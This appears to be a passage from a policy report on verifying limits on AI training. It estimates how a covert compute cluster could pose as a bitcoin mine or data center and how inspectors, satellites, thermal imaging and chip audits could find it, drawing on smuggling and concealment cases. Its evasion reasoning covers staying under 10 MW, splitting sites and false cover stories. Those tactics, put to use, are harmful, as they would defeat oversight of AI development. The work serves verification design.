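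A few foreign smelters are much larger. Bahrain's makes about 1.6 million tonnes a year, which takes more than 2,500 MW. The world makes about 72 million tonnes of aluminum a year, so at most 115 smelters could draw 1,000 MW each, and the real number is probably a few dozen. People in the aluminum business know where they are. A false smelter would also have to receive shiploads of raw material and send out metal, so a smelter is a poor cover even for a cluster that uses the same amount of electricity.

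### How large each cover can get

This table collects the counts. The data center figures are from 2023, except for the last row, and the mine figures are from January 2024.

| Facility power of at least | Data centers, world | Cryptocurrency mines, US | All business sites, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Not counted | At most 2.8 million |
| 1 MW | About 3,000–11,000 | Not counted | At most 280,000 |
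| 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Up to 137 identified | At most 28,000 |
| 100 MW | 110–225 | At most 94, probably a few dozen | At most 2,800 |
| 1,000 MW | About 3 (November 2026) | None identified | A handful at most |

A cluster could pass for a mine up to about 500 MW, which is roughly enough power for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s. But EIA counted only two American mines that large, and both are famous in the industry. A mining cover that depends on not attracting attention probably stops working somewhere below 100 MW.

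Legitimate data centers can use much more power. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15,700 MW. Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 MW, overtaking New Carlisle at 1,037 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, probably also passes 1,000 MW when cooling is included. Epoch counts a whole campus as one data center, even if its buildings are several kilometers apart.

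The Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that proposals for data centers above 100 MW continued at a record pace in the first half of 2026. The largest proposed sites would generate all their own electricity, so no utility company would have a record of their use. The largest site announced by 2025 would use as much electricity as 5 million households, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), or about 5,000 MW.

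Size alone will therefore never expose a false data center, but the owner's story has to change as the site grows. According to the IEA, traditional data centers use 10 to 25 MW, while the largest AI centers can exceed 100 MW. An owner can say that a 20 MW building stores email and bank records. Nobody would believe that of a 1,000 MW campus, since all known data centers of that size are full of AI chips. The owner would have to admit to having the chips and lie about their use, for example by claiming to answer customers' questions with them while actually training a new model.

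An agreement would probably require the owner to declare a site like that, so inspectors would already be inside. They would not have to search for a suspicious building, but they would have difficulty checking the work on a million chips. Pilz and Heim point out that AI clusters and ordinary ones use similar buildings and servers, so it is hard to tell them apart without knowing what hardware is inside. At a declared AI campus, knowing the hardware would not be enough to establish what work the chips were doing.

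A cluster could pass for a data center in two ways. Its operator could claim that the building contains no AI chips, which is plausible up to several tens of megawatts and is true of hundreds or thousands of real data centers. The operator could also claim that it is an AI site doing permitted work, which is plausible at any size but leads to inspections.

Location matters for smaller data centers, as it does for mines. The Frankfurt area has more than 1,100 MW of data centers, over a third of all German capacity, according to Bitkom (2025), a German industry association. Another 10 MW building there would hardly be noticed. Euronews (2026) counted only 35 data centers in Turkey and fewer in several EU countries. Newspapers might well report a new 10 MW site in one of those countries.

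### What happens when mines switch to AI

Many bitcoin miners have an honest reason to buy AI chips. Miners receive new coins for each block of transactions, and in April 2024 that reward fell from 6.25 coins to 3.125. A coin was worth about $64,000 then and about $71,000 in March 2026, so the reward for a block fell from roughly $400,000 to $220,000 over that period. Miners still had to pay for electricity. They also had large grid connections, which AI companies badly wanted.

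Several of the biggest bitcoin mines have switched to AI, at least in part. Core Scientific began converting mines in 2024 for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Galaxy has been turning its Helios mine in West Texas into an AI campus, also for CoreWeave. In November 2025, IREN agreed to run Nvidia chips for Microsoft at its mining campus in Childress, Texas.

Requests to the Texas grid operator show the same pattern. EIA's 2024 article reports 41,000 MW of requests for new mining sites. By December 2025, mining requests had fallen to about 20,000 MW, while data centers had requested around 165,000 MW. Companies often submit requests for sites they never build, so these figures are a better measure of investor interest than of future construction in Texas.

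These conversions make AI equipment at a mine look normal. A few years ago, neighbors or satellite analysts who saw pallets of AI servers and new water-cooling equipment arriving at a bitcoin mine would have had good reason to report it. Now they would probably assume the owner had signed a contract with an AI company. The owner could say so, and claim the chips were not yet switched on.

Conversions of mines to AI sites also give inspectors a reason to suspect every mine. Building a site with 100 MW of grid power can take years, and a mine already has that power. Inspectors looking for places where a large cluster could appear quickly would start with a list of mines, which EIA has more or less compiled already. Each open conversion leaves fewer real mines for a disguised cluster to hide among. If half of the 137 mines became declared AI sites, a cluster posing as a mine would have only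 about 68 others for cover.

A half-converted site would be the most awkward for inspectors. Suppose a 300 MW campus declares 100 MW of AI chips and says that the other 200 MW goes to mining. The grid connection shows only the total, so inspectors would have to check every hall. This would be fairly easy at a declared site, because they would already have the right to enter and mining machines look different from AI servers. On balance, the conversions probably weaken the mining cover, provided that the agreement makes owners declare AI chips when they arrive rather than when they start running.

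Inspectors could also check a mine's income without visiting. With efficient 2025 machines, a real 10 MW mine would have earned between $3.5 million and $6.7 million a year in new coins at March 2026 prices, depending on how much computing power its competitors had. A determined state could buy coins and pretend to have mined them, but this would be harder to fake in the network's public records, which show where newly mined coins first go.

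### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

The table covers the case where inspectors can recognize a false data center once they are inside but have no idea which one to visit. It uses the middle of Pilz and Heim's estimates and fills the gap at 1 MW with the European ratio. The third column gives the number of random visits needed for an even chance of finding one false site. The last column is for a cheater who needs 100 MW in total and splits it among sites at the bottom of each size class, such as ten sites of 10 MW.

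| Size of each site | Honest data centers | Visits to find a single false site | Visits if the false sites total 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 MW | 15,500 | 7,800 | 11 |
| 1–10 MW | 4,000 | 2,000 | 28 |
| 10–100 MW | 400 | 200 | 27 |
| Over 100 MW | 140 | 70 | 70 |

A team that inspects one site a week covers about 50 a year. Finding one false site above 100 MW would take one team about a year and a half, and finding one between 1 and 10 MW would take 40 teams one year. At 0.1 MW, it would take more than 150 teams one year, assuming the cluster is in something its owner calls a data center. If it could be in any of the 280,000 US businesses with a similar power load, inspectors would need 140,000 visits.

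The last column shows that dividing a large cluster into small ones doesn't make it harder to find by this method. There are about ten times as many data centers between 1 and 10 MW as between 10 and 100 MW, but the cheater also needs ten times as many false ones, and inspectors only have to find one of them. The 20 covert sites of about 10 MW each that Scher and Thiergart imagined would be even worse for the cheater, because inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding one after about 14 visits.

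This result has limits. A site of 0.1 MW holds only about 50 H100s, which several of the proposed agreements would allow, so finding one might prove nothing unless inspectors could connect it to the others. Dividing a training run among many sites also requires low-communication training. And the calculation assumes that the cheater must hide among data centers. If the sites could pass for any kind of business, inspectors would need about 195 visits to find one of 1,000 false sites among 280,000. That is more than they would need to find one large site, but one team could still do it in four years.

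Inspectors' work increases most when the cheater needs less computing in total. If the cheater needs 100 MW, inspectors can expect to find part of it within a few dozen visits, whether it is split across ten sites or a hundred. If 1 MW is enough, there may be only one false site among 4,000, and inspectors would need about 2,000 visits to find it.

These numbers are also worldwide, but an agreement between two countries would need inspections only in those two. Pilz and Heim put about 20% of the world's data centers in China. That would be around 80 sites between 10 and 100 MW, few enough for one team to visit them all in under two years. But they were more likely to have missed sites in China than elsewhere, and the number has surely grown since 2023. Even if the true figure is five times higher, eight teams could visit every site in a year, as long as the government let them in and they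 had a complete list of addresses.

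## Tests of finding data centers from above

Nobody has a complete list of data center addresses, so inspectors would have to find some of the sites themselves. Satellites are the obvious tool because they can photograph a building without permission from its owner or government. Planes and drones take sharper pictures and can view a building from the side, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Researchers have done little to test how small a data center must be to look like any other building from above.

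### Clymer's classifier and the ten-megawatt line

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that decides whether a satellite image shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A label in the data describes one of the smallest as a small university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW and may fail below that.

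Their paper doesn't report what images Clymer used to train the program, how many large sites he tested it on, or how often it mistook some other building for a data center. If he tested it on 20 large sites and it found them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such sites in the long run, at 95% confidence. With 100 sites, it could miss up to 3%. The number of false alarms matters even more, because a program can find more real data centers just by labeling more buildings as data centers.

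The sample also had only four small sites, and a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, but they argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW. They add that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. Nobody was disguising the sites in the sample, however, so detection might fail even at larger sites if they are disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

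A lot of training fits under the line, since a 10 MW site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Because the line is set in electrical power, clusters can do more computing and still stay below it as chips become more efficient.

### Cooling equipment as the giveaway

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the classifier's results by the equipment that removes heat from the building, which changes with the size of the cluster:

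| Cluster | Heat | Usual equipment outside | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers | 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3%, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small condensers | 43%, with 58% of all floor space |

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some warm water while fans blow air past it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. At 10 MW they stand on the ground in tall rows, so they would look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters.

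At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead. These are long boxes with fans, placed on the roof or a concrete pad, and one or two can be enough. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same boxes. At 0.1 MW, the outdoor units look like an ordinary shop's air conditioning.

This explanation makes sense, but 3% is still about 175,000 buildings with cooling towers, because almost all American commercial buildings are smaller than 18,500 square meters. Most of those with towers are probably much larger than 2,000 square meters and get rid of much less than 10 MW of heat. To pick out a suspicious one, inspectors would have to measure the cooling equipment and compare it with the size of the building, not just look for a tower.

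Newer chips sit in denser racks, which should make the mismatch between a building's size and its cooling equipment more obvious, although nobody seems to have tested a classifier on buildings that house them. Comparing the two would not help if the chips were in a large building that already had a big cooling plant.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with news stories, company announcements, social media posts and commercial databases. The researchers turn to satellite images once they know roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county in satellite images and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident,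 such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The substation is harder to spot in countries such as China, where it is often inside a building. Permits can provide much of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit. The application may include blueprints and the owner's name, but a covert operator would be unlikely to file an honest one.

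Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products estimates the capacity of each unit from features visible from above, such as the number of fans and their diameter. The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out to about 212 MW.

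Some estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model can also be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which was far too much for a building of that size.

Each cooling tower at the Omaha building can remove about 30 MW of heat, so a 10 MW site could need only a third of one tower's capacity. Smaller sites usually have smaller towers, but the visible difference between a 10 MW cluster and an ordinary building may still be only a few pieces of equipment. The type of equipment isn't conclusive either, because some very large sites use air-cooled chillers. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has rows of them with 24 fans each, and each building there draws about 147 MW.

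Amazon's standard data center design is, for now, a clear exception to Koopmanschap and Barten's rule. Epoch AI writes that the design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. That many chips would probably draw well over 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Converting megawatts to chips adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity of 199,000 H100 equivalents. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100 equivalents for late 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5 because Google would be adding newer chips. An analyst who measured the cooling perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could misjudge computing capacity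 by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI narrows the guess by checking which chips the owner has bought, which works for Google but not for an owner who conceals its purchases.

Epoch AI's list covered about 46% of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put coverage at 15% in November 2025, so it roughly tripled in a year. The listed sites have about 15,700 MW of IT power. If the chips at unlisted sites are equally efficient, they use about another 18,000 MW (4,000 to 37,000 MW across the confidence interval).

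Most of this unlisted computing probably isn't hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out nearly all those that opened before 2024. It says that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or in existing databases, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. Its list is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find and measure sites of hundreds of megawatts, but it provides little evidence about sites of 10 MW, since Epoch AI has hardly looked for them.

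### Watching two sites with known addresses

A trained imagery analyst studied two large data centers for the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation is a think tank that also uses satellite images to study nuclear facilities. Both locations were already public, so the study tested how much outsiders can learn about a site from images, not whether they can find it.

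The first site was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before confirmed this, even though each pixel covered ten meters. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

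The second was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had permission to run 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from a plane showed 35 of them by April 2025. Residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The analyst also estimated a substation's capacity at about 150 MW by comparing it with another of similar size, and the local utility's figures agreed. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

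In both cases the pictures contradicted what a company had said or had permission to do, which is close to what treaty inspectors would need. But turbines and steel frames are outdoors and easy to count, and neither Khazna nor xAI was pretending that its buildings were something else.

The federation is much less confident about finding unknown sites, a task for which it considers satellite images poorly suited. It warns that even data centers of 50 to 100 MW may look too generic to recognize. Smaller ones can occupy ordinary buildings with no distinctive features. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual" because a program would need a great many training images and would have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

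Clymer's results seem to conflict with this, since his program apparently recognized every site above 10 MW, but the two probably concern different tasks. Clymer's program had to recognize data centers in a prepared sample. The federation has in mind a search through a whole country, where very few buildings are targets, and a program that scores well on the sample might not be useful there.

A large government could easily afford the images for such a search. The federation puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one set of images covering China would cost about $140 million. The cheapest images may not be sharp enough, though. Analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify most features of a data center, and they may need 30-centimeter pixels to identify the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

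The federation finds that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. Before the roof goes on, an image may show where the rows of server racks will stand. A cover story for a new building therefore has to fit every stage of construction, and inspectors can check old images years later. If the owner puts chips in an existing warehouse or mine, there may be nothing comparable to see.

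### Heat and exhaust

Thermal cameras can show whether equipment is running. The British satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. According to the company, heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the mine are active. SatVu didn't name the mine, but a Space.com article, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale. It also says the image probably dates from 2023, before the satellite failed. A replacement with the same resolution went into orbit in March 2026.

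An image like this would help inspectors check some cover stories. If an owner said that newly delivered AI chips were not yet switched on, a warm hall would suggest that they were. Repeated images might also show whether a supposed Texas mine really shuts down when electricity is expensive. But heat shows only that a hall is using power, not whether the power is running mining machines or AI chips. SatVu's announcement calls the mine a data center throughout.

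Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. A cold store or a hospital might also have a steady temperature. Small clusters are harder to detect this way. A 2,000-square-meter building covers about 160 pixels in SatVu's thermal images, but a shipping container holding 100 H100e would cover only two or three.

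Exhaust gases can help reveal the very largest sites. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports a NASA satellite instrument's measurements of pollution from the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2. The data center needed almost 1,000 MW for its computers, and the plant is about 1.5 kilometers away. This matters because Koopmanschap and Barten consider private generators an easy way around power monitoring. However, each of the instrument's pixels covers nine square kilometers. A 10 MW generator would produce about a hundredth as much exhaust, which would almost certainly be impossible to distinguish from other sources.

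### Six thousand false alarms

A program that searches a whole country for data centers would need a very low false-alarm rate. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. If the program wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them, it would produce about 6,000 false alarms, and a team that visits 50 sites a year would need 120 years to check them all.

If the country has one false site and the program flags it, the chance that any particular flagged building is that site rises from 1 in 6 million to about 1 in 6,000. That is a large improvement, but a government would want much better odds before asking to search someone's building. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would leave 600 buildings to visit, which would take one team 12 years.

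To show with 95% confidence that a program's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to run it on about 3,000 buildings that aren't data centers without a single false alarm. The buildings would also have to be typical of the country being searched, because a program trained on American data centers might do worse in China or the Emirates, where many substations are indoors.

Other records could shorten the list before anyone looks at pictures. At most 28,000 American business sites can average 10 MW, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 28 false alarms. The real rate would probably be higher, because sites that use this much power are more likely to have large cooling plants, which cause false alarms. A 5% rate would produce about 1,400.

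Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records because the two methods are independent. The methods use different equipment, but both can mistake a large hospital or chip factory for a data center, because these buildings also have big cooling plants and draw power day and night. Two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of buildings would together wrongly flag 0.01% if their errors were unrelated, and 1% if they always made the same errors. The true figure is somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it.

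Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centers, since these buildings need many specialized parts besides chips. Such records would help identify a data center disguised as a factory, because a real factory has little reason to order those parts. They would not help much with a training cluster disguised as an ordinary cloud data center, because both need most of the same parts.

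### Recognizing a data center is not enough

Clymer's program was built to detect whether a building is a data center, but an agreement would restrict what the computers inside are used for. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. If the owner of a covert cluster claims to run an ordinary cloud data center, even a perfect classifier's output would be consistent with that claim. The classifier would mainly be useful for adding the address to the list of sites for inspectors to visit.

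Classifiers are more useful when the owner claims the building is something other than a data center. If a classifier flags a supposed cold store as a likely data center, inspectors have a good reason to ask questions. A supposed Bitcoin mine is an intermediate case, since real mines also have heavy power equipment and cooling. A classifier might flag many real mines, and the owner of a fake one could point out that his looks just like them.

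Backup generators might help distinguish cryptocurrency mines from AI data centers, though their absence wouldn't prove that a building was a mine. Many miners are willing to switch off when power is expensive, so they have less need for diesel generators than a company whose customers expect constant service. But a training cluster can pause too, and Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load.

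As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that used deliberately disguised sites or tried to distinguish bitcoin mines from AI data centers. In the closest recent work, Teague and colleagues assess whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal data centers on the seabed. Their site is hypothetical and would be out of sight, so the analysis can't show how well a visible building would pass for something else.

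A test on bitcoin mines would be fairly easy to set up. Several American mines have openly switched to AI, and archives should hold satellite images of them from before and after. Researchers could mix these with images of mines that never switched and test whether analysts or a program can pick out the ones that hold AI chips. The results would still be a best case for inspectors, because none of the owners would be trying to deceive anyone.

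## Known cases of concealed or misdescribed facilities

No agreement limiting AI training is in force yet, so there are no violations to study. The closest cases involve stolen electricity, property deals, smuggled chips and a uranium plant. In each, the owner hid what a building was for, who would use it or where the equipment had gone.

| Case | Size | What outsiders saw or heard | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
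|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bitcoin mines | About 0.1 MW each | Shops and houses | Perhaps nine months on average | Heat, power readings, neighbors |
| Project Sail, Georgia | 370,000 m² planned | "Light industrial" land | Unknown | Planning records |
| Megaspeed (alleged smuggling) | 50,000 chips missing at first | A cloud company in Singapore | About a year until an investigation | Investigators and an audit |
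| Fordow, Iran | 3,000 m² | Tunnels on a military base | Up to seven years | Western intelligence services |

### Bitcoin mines in Malaysian shops and houses

Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia if the owner pays taxes and the electricity bill, but thousands of miners steal the power. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 illegal sites between 2020 and August 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

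Many of these mines are small. Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026) describes raids on seven premises in the state of Perlis, where police seized 259 mining machines, an average of 37 per building. A mining machine typically draws about 3 kW, so each building would have used around 0.1 MW. That is enough to run about 60 H100s, which could do 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. This would exceed the limits in MIRI's draft treaty but not the higher limits in other proposals.

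The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how Malaysian officials search for illegal bitcoin mines. Drones scan for unexpected heat above rows of shops and abandoned houses, while police on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained of strange bird noises, which were recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. In Perlis, police acted on reports of power disruptions.

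The utility's losses give a rough idea of how long a mine lasts. The energy ministry put the losses at about $1.1 billion over the period, or $80,000 for each site the utility found. At around $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Malaysian businesses pay, $80,000 buys nine months of power for a 0.1 MW mine. Some mines probably last much longer. According to the Perlis police chief, the seven sites there cost the utility an estimated RM15.55 million. The machines found at those sites would have needed more than four years to use that much electricity, though the figure may include penalties or power used by machines that had already been removed.

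These raids also show how much good leads help. Tenaga Nasional found about 47 sites a week, while inspectors choosing data centers at random would need thousands of visits to find one false site of 0.1 MW. Yet after over five years of raids, Malaysia was still losing about RM700 million a year to the mining, a deputy minister told Malay Mail (2026) in May. That works out to a steady load of around 160 MW, or more than 1,400 mines of the Perlis size.

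A covert AI cluster of the same size would probably be harder to find, because its owner could pay the electricity bill. A legal connection avoids both the losses that lead utilities to investigate stolen power and the neighborhood blackouts that a badly wired mine can cause. Miners can relocate more easily, though, because they can move 37 independent machines to another empty shop in a day or two, while a training cluster has to be reassembled as a whole.

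A large mine can also operate in an odd place for years. One moved into ElementX Mall, an enormous, half-empty shopping center overlooking the Strait of Malacca, in early 2022. Its machines were gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of them went viral. The mine may have been legal, so its owners may have had little to hide.

### Data centers under code names

American developers often keep large AI projects quiet, usually without breaking any law. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* explains how a company can buy land through an unfamiliar subsidiary and give the project a code name. One ordinary reason is that landowners raise their prices when they learn the buyer is a very rich company.

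Project Sail in Coweta County, Georgia, began with talks about rezoning rural land for "light industrial" use. The plan is now for nine data center buildings with more than four million square feet (about 370,000 square meters) of floor space. At the median power density of large American cloud sites, they would draw nearly 600 MW. The public first associated the project with a company called Atlas Development, but Prologis, a much larger property company, is now developing it.

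The description "light industrial" was not false. Many local planning codes have no category for data centers because officials wrote them before one was needed. In Ashville, Ohio, the official wording was "data processing, hosting and related services". An inspector who searched planning records for "data center" could therefore miss a site of several hundred megawatts even if its developer had described it truthfully.

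The scale of a project is harder to hide than the name of its user. Agreements with local governments may list new substations, water pipes and roads long before anyone names the tenant, and utility regulators keep records of large power connections. In Indiana, environmental permit documents for "Project Louie" identify it as a six-building data center campus. A huge windowless building will also stand out in a county that has no data center yet, and 39% of planned American data centers are in such counties.

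The developers in these cases did not have to declare anything to an international inspector. If an agreement required them to declare every large data center before construction, vague paperwork would itself be a violation. It would also be a much weaker cover, since inspectors could ask who would use 600 MW for light industry.

### Smuggled chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have made a business of getting around the rules. Estimates of how much they have moved differ enormously:

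- C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university and research contracts over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years.
- Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought there were about 25,000 restricted chips in China.
- Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.
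- Epoch AI counts allegations covering almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

The first figure is low because C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases with a statistical model. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI warns that its total is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since no court has ruled on most of the allegations.

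Some single orders of smuggled chips would fill a building of the size this report considers. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Together, those chips would draw 4 to 5 MW from the grid and could complete a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

Most of what the public knows comes from paperwork and from sellers who were willing to talk. C4ADS searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents to help The New York Times identify buyers, and smugglers have described their deals to journalists. This openness makes sense because the buyers were mostly breaking American law, not their own country's. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a contract in which a Chinese state institute stated that it was buying four restricted chips for a communications platform. If such a purchase broke an agreement that China had signed,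 the contract would probably stay out of public records.

American enforcement has also been limited. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly neither Chinese law nor an agreement between the two governments lets them investigate inside China. An inspectorate with enough funding and the right to enter buildings should do better.

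### The chips that an audit could not find

The Megaspeed case tested chip accounting done with the manufacturer's help. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 chips from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 would need 85 to 100 MW if they were H100s.

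Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were there. But two of the eight data center operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips, and whether it did is still unresolved.

The investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents checked sites with the Singapore police. Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In November 2026, Malaysia was still investigating whether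 chips had left the country.

The manufacturer knew the buyer, the number of chips and many of the addresses, but still failed to find 37% of the chips at the first attempt. If Nvidia's later statement is right, this was mostly due to bad records and unvisited warehouses. That would ease concerns about smuggling, but inspections would remain a concern because an inspector can't tell a badly organized company from a dishonest one during such an audit.

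Comparing an order's power needs with the available data center capacity can be enough to raise suspicion. In another case described by Grunewald, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. They would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and received them anyway.

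### The plans for 115,000 chips in Xinjiang

In 2025 Bloomberg found plans for 39 AI data centers in western China, mostly in Xinjiang, that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total (summarized in Tom's Hardware, *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*). One state-owned site in Yiwu County would hold about 80,500 of the chips, which would draw roughly 140 to 160 MW. One of the smaller projects was for 5,000 H100s.

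Bloomberg found all this in investment approvals, tenders and company filings, in which the developers named the chips they wanted. Construction was under way at Yiwu, with a large solar tower to supply power.

There was no proof that the chips had arrived. People familiar with American investigations had not heard of the projects and doubted that smugglers could supply over 100,000 chips to one country, let alone one region. The officials estimated that there were 25,000 chips in all of China, which would fill less than a third of the Yiwu site. Other estimates of smuggling are much higher, so the plans weren't impossible, but a local developer might also have listed well-known chips in an application to attract investors.

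In May 2026 C4ADS reported on Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 that mention American and Taiwanese technology in data center projects across the region. The semiconductors in its case study of a vocational school were too weak for the export rules to cover. The report confirms that American hardware reaches Xinjiang, but it falls far short of confirming 115,000 restricted chips.

The building at Yiwu is therefore visible, but its contents are uncertain. Only a visit or the sales records could show whether the halls held 80,500 H100s, a few thousand weaker chips or nothing.

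### Renting chips in another country

A company that rents chips abroad can use a data center that is openly full of AI chips and misdescribe only its identity or its work. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. Until November 2026, renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

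The US Commerce Department changed this with a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or several other countries. Data centers that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a license. Operators must also identify their end users.

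The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, as in one of the MIRI draft's definitions of an H100e. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which draw 1.3 to 1.5 MW. A Rubin scores about 140,000 with 8-bit numbers, so 86 Rubins reach the threshold. They fill little more than one rack and draw about 0.4 MW.

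This limit is well below the size at which satellites reliably recognize a data center, but the rule relies on sellers and operators, who have contracts and customer records, rather than on anyone spotting a building. It also adds up the computing power in linked data centers, so a customer can't stay under the limit by renting 500 H100s in each of several connected sites.

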